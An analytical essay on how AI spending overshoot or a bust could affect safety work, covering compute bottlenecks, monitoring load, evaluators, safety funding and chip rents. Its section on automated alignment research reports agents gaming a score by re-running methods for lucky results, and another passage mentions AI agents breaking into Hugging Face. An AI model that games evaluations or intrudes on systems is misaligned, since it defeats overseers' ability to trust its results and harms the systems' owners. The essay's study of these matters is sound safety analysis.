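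More money can't quickly remove the physical limits. In the spring, buyers waited about 128 weeks for large power transformers, and Nvidia had booked over half of Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's capacity for joining processors and memory into one package, as Tom's Hardware reported. The International Energy Agency thought grid delays could threaten about a fifth of planned data centres. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13% because small power-management and control chips were scarce, even as hyperscalers raised their budgets. Local opposition is another limit. Data centres' power and water use and their effect on household bills became central issues in the US midterm campaigns, according to Investing News Network.

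While these limits hold, extra spending mostly raises prices, and much of the extra compute arrives later, after suppliers have expanded. Goldman Sachs projects total AI investment of about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, and one of its critical assumptions is that such bottlenecks lengthen construction. An overshoot would therefore affect safety teams later than financial markets, and probably more gradually.

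### Why inference capacity matters as well as training

Training compute largely determines how capable a model is. Inference compute determines how many copies can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Some dangers grow with the number of copies, because a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) can attempt more cyberattacks or run more AI experiments than one equally skilled agent.

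Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, and that this capacity more than triples each year. Leading developers can increase their own capacity faster than that for a while. Epoch AI says most AI compute probably goes to other users, so a developer with enough money can buy a larger share. The number of agents it runs could then rise steeply even if total spending only matched projections.

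A simple formula gives the number of agents that can run at once:

number of agents = inference compute / compute per agent

Take a developer that runs 30,000 agents at a time on an internal platform:

| Inference compute | Compute per agent | Agents at once (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 30,000 |
| Doubles | Unchanged | 60,000 |
| Doubles | Halves | 120,000 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 30,000 |

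Better algorithms and chips reduce the compute each agent needs, but harder work increases it. Epoch AI's estimate has a wide range because the amount of text a model must process with each request varies. An agent working through a large codebase can need many times the compute of one answering short questions. A developer may also use extra compute to let agents think for longer instead of running more of them, in which case the number to supervise would stay the same but each agent would do more between human checks.

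Suppose an automated monitor refers one agent in 1,000 to a person each day. If the number of agents grows from 30,000 to 120,000, the number of cases people review each day rises from 30 to 120. To keep it at 30, the monitor would have to refer only one agent in 4,000, without missing more of the real problems. Otherwise the developer needs four times as many reviewers or has to accept hastier reviews.

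### Can evaluators and regulators keep up?

Faster compute growth would also bring new capabilities sooner. In the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, a milestone due in two years would arrive about five months early if the logarithm of compute grew 1.25 times as fast as before. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 5.6 months. An evaluation that takes two months would then take 36% of a doubling period instead of 29%. Evaluators would have to test faster, or developers would have to wait longer before release while their competitors moved ahead.

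Evaluators were already struggling to measure model capabilities in 2026. Anthropic reported that METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. A result of "at least 16 hours" sets no upper limit, which is a serious gap for a regulator, who usually needs to know what a model can't do. Other tests also become too easy quickly. In 2024, models reproduced about 20% of the published research in a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and fifteen months later they had reached its ceiling.

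Longer tasks take more work to add to a test because someone has to measure how long they take a skilled person. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks takes 2,400 hours if each task lasts 16 hours, and about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, if each lasts a working month. Evaluators can hire many people at once, which costs money, or estimate the times, which makes the results less reliable.

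Human review is also a bottleneck inside the companies. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, the limit has become how much of it people can check, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. These figures show how quickly the amount of code can outgrow people's capacity to check it, though they don't measure how many changes were dangerous.

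Regulators would have to deal with more sites, more companies and more models above legal thresholds. Microsoft alone added 55 data centres in the two quarters to September, Martin reported. Anthropic and OpenAI are also becoming builders themselves, according to Klein (2026) in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*. An agency that had planned to supervise a few large cloud companies would need inspectors and technical staff for these new operators, but legislatures rarely increase an agency's budget as fast as AI investment grows.

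Spending above projections would also make security harder. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. More capable models are worth more to a thief, and each data centre that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Klein quotes Anthropic's plan to have specialised outside operators manage some of its sites, which means vetting more people with access to the buildings. An overshoot would therefore require more spending on security to keep the risk of theft from rising.

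### More compute for safety work

The same chips can help with the extra work. If a developer reserves 5% of its inference compute for automated monitoring, the monitoring grows as the developer runs more agents. Alignment researchers could run more experiments, and evaluators could test a model many more times before release. AI systems could also write some of the new test tasks, though people would still have to check that the tasks measured the right thing.

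Developers are unlikely to reserve much compute for safety work merely because they have more of it. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold, so paying customers would probably take most of any extra capacity. Safety work would get compute more reliably from a fixed share that a developer commits to or a regulator requires than from whatever is left over.

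Large build-outs are also easy to find. A big data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and transformers that its owner may have ordered more than two years ahead. Regulators can use that time to hire staff and agree on reporting rules. But they can't tell from the outside whether the chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. This also limits the use of site counts in checking compliance with international agreements.

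### How an overshoot can turn into a bust

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecom boom relative to the size of the economy. They are now on course to spend more than that. By the second quarter, large technology companies had also committed nearly $2 trillion to future hardware and memory purchases (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*).

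Orders on this scale can produce overbuilding even if demand never falls. Suppose customers want twice as much inference as the industry can supply, and capacity triples each year because companies have already ordered the equipment. If demand then only doubles each year, the shortage shrinks quickly:

| Year | Capacity | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2 |
| One year later | 3 | 4 |
| Two years later | 9 | 8 |

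After two years, the industry would still be paying for idle chips. Companies that borrowed against future rental income would run short of money first. The largest companies have less protection than they used to. Epoch AI calculates that their combined free cash flow will reach zero or turn negative if capex stays on trend.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such worries are overblown. She told Barron's that revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy much of the hyperscalers' capacity, shows that people will pay for AI. That growth is good evidence of real demand but weaker evidence that demand will keep growing as fast as capacity, and investors still fund much of the two companies' spending.

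Spending above projections would first increase the need for monitoring, testing and security, as new data centres opened and developers trained larger models in them. If investors then withdrew, those needs would stay high for another year or more, because developers would still be releasing models trained on hardware ordered earlier. Evaluators could therefore have their heaviest workload just as their funders were losing money.

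## Would safety research gain or lose in a downturn?

A spending slowdown could give researchers more time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is behind, and if slower spending delayed a dangerously capable system from four years away to six, researchers would have two more years to learn how to control it. This assumes that research continues at about its old pace during the delay, but a downturn could slow research too, because AI companies employ many of the researchers, and much of the money for the others comes from donors whose wealth depends on AI shares.

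### Which safety work needs time, and which needs compute

Some safety work mostly needs time, so a slowdown would help it with almost no downside, as long as someone still pays the salaries. A new researcher takes years to train, however many chips the industry owns. Theorists need time to find mistakes in each other's arguments, and standards bodies go through several drafts before companies and governments agree on how to test a model.

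Other work needs frontier models or a lot of compute. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one. Evaluators can't observe a behaviour until a model shows it. If new capabilities arrive two years late, researchers will spend part of the extra time waiting for the systems in which they could first see the problems.

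| Work | What limits it | Effect of slower AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Researchers' time | More finished before a given capability arrives |
| Training researchers | Years of supervision | More trained people by then |
| Standards | Rounds of drafting and agreement | Rules go out of date less quickly |
| Interpretability at scale | Large models and compute | Longer with each generation, but later access to the next |
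| Tests of new systems | The systems themselves | Better tests of known dangers, later sight of new ones |
| Automated alignment research | Capable AI agents and compute | The agents improve more slowly too |

Waiting longer for new models would have some value, because it would give researchers time to finish studying the current ones. They now often have to leave a model half understood because its successor has come out. But the last row could come to matter more than the others, because AI agents have begun to do alignment research themselves.

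### What automated alignment research can do so far

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) followed with a larger test on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads).

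For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

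(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve results on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. The monitor also rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents,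 because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours on all ten failures would cost $9,600, the same as 64 hours of human work. Training chips cost extra, but half an hour on one H200 is cheap. A small nonprofit could afford this kind of research even after losing half its grants, and Anthropic has released the software for others to use.

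The research was cheap partly because Anthropic had already paid to build the model that did it, and partly because the failures show up in short tests. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so studying them would take many long, expensive runs. They warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. They also tried a more realistic task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had brought it to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Only a team with access to an unreleased frontier model could run that experiment.

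The evidence is still narrow. The study covered only problems that people already knew how to measure, and it did not check whether the improvements survive further training. The retrained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, but the test for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method hoping for a lucky score.

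If AI agents take over much of alignment research, slower AI progress will delay those agents as well as the dangerous systems. A developer short of compute would also have to choose between running long alignment experiments and serving paying customers. The argument that extra time would help safety research is therefore strongest for work that people do without frontier models, and it gets weaker as more of the research is automated.

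### What happens to safety teams inside companies

A company short of cash has an obvious reason to protect products that bring in revenue this year before research that may pay off in five. The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 include some examples. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people at its largest, to about seven in October 2022. It eliminated the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, although it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. These teams worked mainly on fairness and harm from products, and Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI, so the cases are only a rough guide to how a frontier developer would treat its alignment researchers.

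Safety teams can also lose out when money is plentiful. In 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on aligning highly capable systems and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and said it had struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company put safety and research under one executive. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Merging safety with research could bring safety staff closer to decisions about training, but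 it could also make their budget easier to cut without anyone outside noticing.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator on the case. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. In the same statement, published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and still investing heavily in ways to monitor its models.

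All of these changes came during a boom in AI investment, so they can't show what a downturn would do, but they do show that a safety team's position depends on its managers as well as on the company's income. Some safety work would probably survive budget cuts because customers need it. For example, a company can't easily sell agents that obey hidden instructions or attack other firms' systems. Customer demand doesn't protect research into problems that today's models don't yet have, or work with outside investigators, which can embarrass the company that pays for it.

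### Donors who own AI shares

Philanthropy pays for much of the independent safety work. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving, the foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth.

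Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could halve the capital of many safety donors, because they hold those shares and other investments would probably fall at the same time. He thought safety advocates might also lose credibility. But he expected funding to tighten less than it had in 2023, and if AI progress slowed as well, the field would have more time to work with its smaller budget. Some donors hold AI shares because the shares should make them richer if AI advances fastest, which is when safety work is most urgent.

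That hedge works badly if prices fall before progress slows. Donors lose money on the day of a crash, perhaps one to three years before progress visibly slows. Share prices can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to AI capabilities, such as higher interest rates. In both cases, safety organisations would lose money while the danger kept growing as fast as before. The shares also give donors a financial interest in the companies' growth, which is awkward for anyone funding work to restrict them.

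The tightening in 2023 followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Fortune (2022) put its awards at $160 million by 1 September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned the same day and said in a statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed.

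Only part of this money was for AI safety. Another of Bankman-Fried's charities had promised the news organisation ProPublica a grant in instalments. After the collapse, ProPublica learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. An organisation that hires staff against a multi-year promise faces the same risk. Organisations working on long-term risks had also made plans that relied on hundreds of millions of dollars a year that the fund had not yet awarded, and they had to drop those plans.

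A fall in AI shares would be less sudden than the failure of FTX, where most of the money turned out to be missing. A foundation whose investments halve can still pay this year's grants. But an AI crash would hit Coefficient Giving, Anthropic's shareholders and the developers' own safety budgets at the same time, whereas FTX was one donor and others could partly fill the gap.

Coefficient Giving's funding is now somewhat more varied. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz provided over $200 million in 2025. That was about a fifth of the foundation's total for the year, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts at over $1 billion. The foundation expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Halving that would return it to roughly its 2025 level, which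 would mainly hurt organisations that had expanded since.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They no longer profit from the stake personally, but its value still rises and falls with the company's. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company listed this autumn. If the share price halved, the promised gift would be worth half as much. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they can't yet protect their planned gifts against a fall in the price.

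These sums are so large that even a crash might leave more money than safety organisations have ever had. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if the assets lost half their value. The lower figure is about nine times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year. Nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety. The timing of the donations and the new donors' choice of causes may matter more than the share price to organisations that need money in 2027.

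### How a downturn could help

Layoffs at AI companies would put experienced engineers on the job market. Nonprofits and public agencies can't match the pay at frontier developers, and Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have found it hard to keep staff. With fewer companies competing for the same people, these organisations would have a better chance of hiring. If pay for researchers fell by 20%, half the old budget would pay for 62.5% of the old staff. But organisations can hire only if their own funding does not fall too far, and some would freeze recruitment when the best candidates became available.

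Universities and nonprofits could also run larger experiments if weak demand for AI made chips cheaper to rent. This would help most with research on open models. Some of the most important tests require access to a developer's newest unreleased system, which cheaper chips would not give outsiders.

Evaluators would eventually have fewer new models to test. They now have to choose between examining the latest model before its release and building better tests for later ones. With more time between releases, they could do both.

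### Weighing extra time against lost money

A simple calculation shows how large a budget cut would cancel out the benefit of a delay. Suppose that a given capability is *T* years away, that a downturn delays it by *D* years, and that a fraction *f* of the annual safety budget survives. Without the downturn, researchers do *T* years of work at today's budget before the capability arrives. With the downturn, they do *f* × (*T* + *D*) years of such work. The two are equal when

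*f* = *T* / (*T* + *D*)

If a downturn delays a capability by two years but halves the safety research budget, the total amount of research done before the capability arrives stays the same only if it was originally two years away. If it was one year away, researchers get the equivalent of 1.5 years of fully funded work instead of one, and if it was four years away, they get three instead of four.

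A downturn looks best when dangerous systems are close only because this calculation assumes the same two-year delay in every case. In the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth doubles the remaining wait, so half the annual safety budget funds the same total amount of work, however long the original wait. More generally, safety research neither gains nor loses if its budget falls by the same proportion as compute growth.

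The lag between a crash and slower progress changes the answer again. In the last column of the table, the safety budget halves immediately, but AI progress continues at its old speed for a year before slowing to half that speed.

| Original years to the capability | Work without a downturn | Half budget, two-year delay | Half budget, progress halves after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
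| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |

Work is measured in years at today's budget. With the lag, the cut always removes half a year of work. That is a small loss if the capability was eight years away, but half of all the work if it was one year away, because the system then arrives on schedule and researchers have had half the money to prepare for it.

The calculation assumes that every researcher-year is equally useful and that the budget would otherwise have stayed flat. Safety funding has been growing, so the real loss could be larger. The calculation also leaves out compute, which matters more as agents do more of the research. But most of the loss in the last column comes from the first year, before AI progress slows. A safety organisation with reserves equal to half a year's budget could keep all its staff through that year and, on these assumptions, lose nothing.

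## Would a bust leave cheap computing power that speeds AI up later?

A bust would slow AI progress at first, but the chips would still exist. If buyers could get them for a fraction of the original price, progress might later speed up, and safety researchers might lose some of the time they had gained. A compute overhang exists when far more compute is available than AI developers currently use. This worries safety researchers because a developer that suddenly used the spare compute could make a large jump in capability with little warning.

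### How the idea became an argument for speed

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if software was the hard part of human-level AI, computers would be cheap and plentiful by the time someone wrote it. Whoever owned the software could then run a great many copies at once. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), and Nick Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In these early versions of the argument, computing power kept growing for reasons unrelated to AI while researchers looked for the right program.

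OpenAI later used the idea to argue for shorter timelines. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", so the first such systems would have fewer spare chips to expand onto.

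The argument works only if chips accumulate regardless of what AI developers do. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this expansion would create more of the compute that OpenAI had argued was a danger. By 2026, AI companies' own orders were paying for most of the growth in AI chips, so a collapse in AI investment would also slow that growth.

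Compute can pile up in three ways, and a bust mainly causes one of them:

- **Idle chips after a bust.** Customers stop paying for capacity that companies have already built, and the chips wait for a cheaper use.
- **Better chips during a pause in training.** Developers stop training larger models, but chip makers keep improving and selling their products. The first large run after the pause can then be much bigger than the last one before it.
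- **Better algorithms on existing chips.** Researchers find a way to get more capability from the same hardware, so every chip already installed becomes more useful at once.

A bust would allow a much smaller jump in the size of training runs than a pause would. The made-up industry described earlier starts with 7 units of compute, and two years of growth on trend raise its stock to 31. If developers trained no large models during those years, their next run could be 4.4 times as large as before. If a bust halves spending, the stock reaches only 13.7 units, and by the same calculation the next run could be about twice as large. OpenAI's argument therefore applies more directly to deliberate pauses, including the slower development that industry leaders called for in September, than to a bust.

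### How defaults would lower rents

Suppose a neocloud pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, expects to use it for four years and spends 50 cents an hour to run it. It must rent the chip out for about $1.64 an hour to break even, before interest. If rents fall below that, or a large customer leaves, the company may default. The lender takes the chip, which has three years of use left, and sells it for, say, $12,000. The new owner breaks even at 96 cents an hour and can undercut every competitor that paid full price, which pushes some of them into default too.

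Chip rents can fall to the cash cost of running the chip, below which an owner saves money by switching it off. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* estimates that the supply of AI chips will catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents for older chips will fall toward this cost, though its projections for 2027 and 2028 are rough. It also notes that chips make up at least half of what a data centre has to finance and are poor security for a loan because their resale value declines.

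Long contracts delay the process, but some let customers leave early. SpaceX's agreements allow Anthropic and Google to cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews. A neocloud with a five-year loan against a contract like that could lose its income long before it repays the debt.

### What a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes

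10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, so it needs 31 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rents for both on 28 November.

| Chip | Chip-hours | Rent per hour | Cost of the run | Cost at a third of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 69 million | $2.95 | $205 million | $68 million |
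| B200 | 31 million | $9.52 | $294 million | $98 million |

At these prices, training is cheaper on the older chip, even though it takes more than twice as many hours. The B200's higher price outweighs its speed advantage in training because customers who run large models for users will pay extra for its memory and networking.

Electricity for the whole run would cost about $8 million if an H100 and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, space and repairs together cost more than that. With total running costs of 50 cents an hour per H100, as in the example above, the run would cost at least $35 million however deep the bust.

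A developer must also pay for experiments before the final run. If those took nine times as much compute as the run, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implied, a newcomer would need about $2 billion of H100 time at November's rents, or $680 million if rents fell to a third of that level. Copying published methods would reduce the cost, so cheap chips would help a follower more than a company trying to find the next advance.

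### Why the later speed-up might be small

Compute gets cheaper even without a bust. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, as in the earlier example, the cost of a given calculation falls to a third in a little over three years. A bust that cut rents to a third overnight would bring that drop forward by about three years. The advantage would shrink as better chips arrived, so a developer that waited two years for investors to return would miss most of it.

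How fast old chips lose their value depends on the work they do. Epoch AI's model, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), implies that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests at once as an H200, a chip from the previous generation. To compete for that work, an H200 would have to rent for about an eighth of the GB300's price. The real gap could differ, since a GB300 reached only about half its modelled throughput in a test on the Kimi K3 model. Epoch AI expects a gain of only 2.2 times from the next chip, Nvidia's VR200, so chips left idle in 2027 might lose value more slowly than the H200 did.

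The investor Michael Burry has accused cloud companies of overstating how long their chips will last. Rising rents for old chips seemed to refute him in August, as 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) argued. But high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what old chips would earn in a glut, because customers in a shortage have no alternative.

Cheap chips also need to be in the right place, because a 10^26 FLOP run needs tens of thousands of them connected by a fast network. A lender that sells the servers in small lots destroys much of the value of having them connected. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that large amounts of compute available soon can cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, while the same capacity would cost about $12 billion at $3 per chip-hour. That premium gives lenders a strong reason to sell a finished site whole. The reason is weaker for unfinished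 sites, where the chips may still be in crates and the grid connection years away.

The most serious objection is that a bust stops new supply. If the made-up industry has 9.8 units after a year of halved spending but customers use only 6, use can jump by 63% when demand returns, without any new chips. That would feel sudden after a slump, but developers would still have about a third less compute than the 15 units they would have had if spending had stayed on trend. They would overtake the old trend only if better algorithms made up the difference.

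### Optical fibre and mining chips

Telecom companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than their customers needed. By industry estimates, less than 5% of the US network was in use in 2001. Global Crossing, which had built undersea and long-distance cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion of assets. ST Telemedia of Singapore later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $407 million. Cheap capacity helped later internet companies, and by 2005 Google was reportedly buying unused fibre.

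Glass fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can send more data through an old strand by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip that sat idle for four years would be about two generations old. Better algorithms can raise its output, as new equipment does for fibre, but they raise the output of new chips too. The building and its grid connection are the parts of an AI data centre most like fibre, because they can serve several generations of chips. When power is scarce, they might be the most valuable assets a bankrupt neocloud leaves behind.

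Cryptocurrency mining provides two more recent cases. Miners of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, used the same graphics cards as gamers. Ether fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December, and miners sold their cards or stopped buying new ones. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 24% lower than a year earlier, partly because shops were still clearing unsold cards.

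Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Its miners had been making about 900 trillion guesses a second, equivalent to roughly 15 million mid-range graphics cards making 60 million guesses a second each, though some miners used specialised machines. Frontier AI progress did not visibly speed up afterwards. Many of the cards had only 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory and slow connections to one another, so AI developers kept buying data-centre chips.

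The mining busts did help one AI company. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner, bought graphics cards cheaply from struggling competitors and then started renting out computing power. Years later it leased sites from Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had gone bankrupt in 2022. If a bust left today's AI chips idle, they would be much more useful for AI than mining cards were, but far less durable than fibre. A bust would therefore most likely bring a few years of cheap computing power, followed by a longer period in which the surviving companies reuse the sites.

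### Chip rents in 2026

GPU rental prices fell for most of the boom. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's price falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, a drop of 58% without any bust. Then demand for AI agents grew faster than supply. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

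Chip rents kept rising into the autumn. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compared current rents with January's, using data from Ornn, a start-up that tracks them. Asianet Newsable reported increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

Signs of weakness appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews relayed The Information's figures, and IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) relayed SemiAnalysis' report on SpaceX. The B200 and B300 in the table are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

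| Price | Period | Change | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, on demand | 8–24 November | down 8.8% | Ornn |
| Blackwell chips in small SpaceX clusters | by 25 November | from about $15 to $10–12 | SemiAnalysis |
| Two Blackwell chips, three- to five-year contracts | since October | down up to 20% | Featherless AI's chief executive, in The Information |
| Some advanced chips, multi-year contracts | recent weeks | down 30–40% | one executive, in The Information |
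| B200, weekly reading | week to 28 November | up 4.7% | EconoTimes |
| B300, weekly reading | week to 28 November | down 5.7% | EconoTimes |

A single unnamed executive reported the largest fall, so that figure deserves less weight than the rest. But at one trading event, 59% of participants were selling chips and only 23% were buying. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were trying to pass them on (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

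Part of the surplus came from a change in US policy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and operators in Southeast Asia began offering their chips to other customers. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) reported that a server with eight B300s cost about $3 million in China and $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. That gap suggests the rule moved chips away from willing buyers, which could lower US rents even if worldwide demand had not changed. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) also attributed the surplus to expensive financing and data-centre bottlenecks, which had reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

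None of this amounts to a bust yet. Rents for the B200 were still far above their January level, and Elon Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising. In a bust, rents would probably fall for large clusters as well as small ones, and lenders would probably sell repossessed equipment.

### Why rents and credit can move in different directions

A spot rent is the price of capacity available immediately, without a long commitment. Providers usually leave their posted on-demand price alone until they have too many idle chips or none left, so the number of free chips changes before the price does. This delay appears in SemiAnalysis' figures, where the composite H100 price stayed near $2.80 between January and March 2026 while the range for one-year contracts rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70.

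The price of a long contract depends on the rents both sides expect over its term. Suppose a chip rents for $10 an hour today, and traders expect $6 next year and $4 the year after. A three-year contract is then worth about $6.67 an hour. If they lower their expectations to $4 and $2, the contract price falls by 20%, to $5.33, while today's rent stays at $10. A fall in multi-year rents can therefore be a sign of a coming glut before any chips sit idle.

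Expectations about the chip shortage seem to have changed during 2026. In April, Silicon Data (2026) reported that long contracts cost about as much as on-demand capacity, and sometimes more, because buyers wanted guaranteed access to chips. By late November, according to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX was offering capacity for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, at most half what it was then charging for small clusters. Bulk discounts may explain some of the difference, but the offer suggests that SpaceX expected the shortage to ease.

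Lenders care most about the chance that a borrower can't pay. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, put the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at about 18% in late November, while banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan to the company, secured on chips and tied to a contract with Meta. The banks were relying on Meta's ability to pay. Expensive credit can also raise chip rents, if neoclouds can't borrow to install more chips, or lower them, if start-ups can't raise the money to rent as many.

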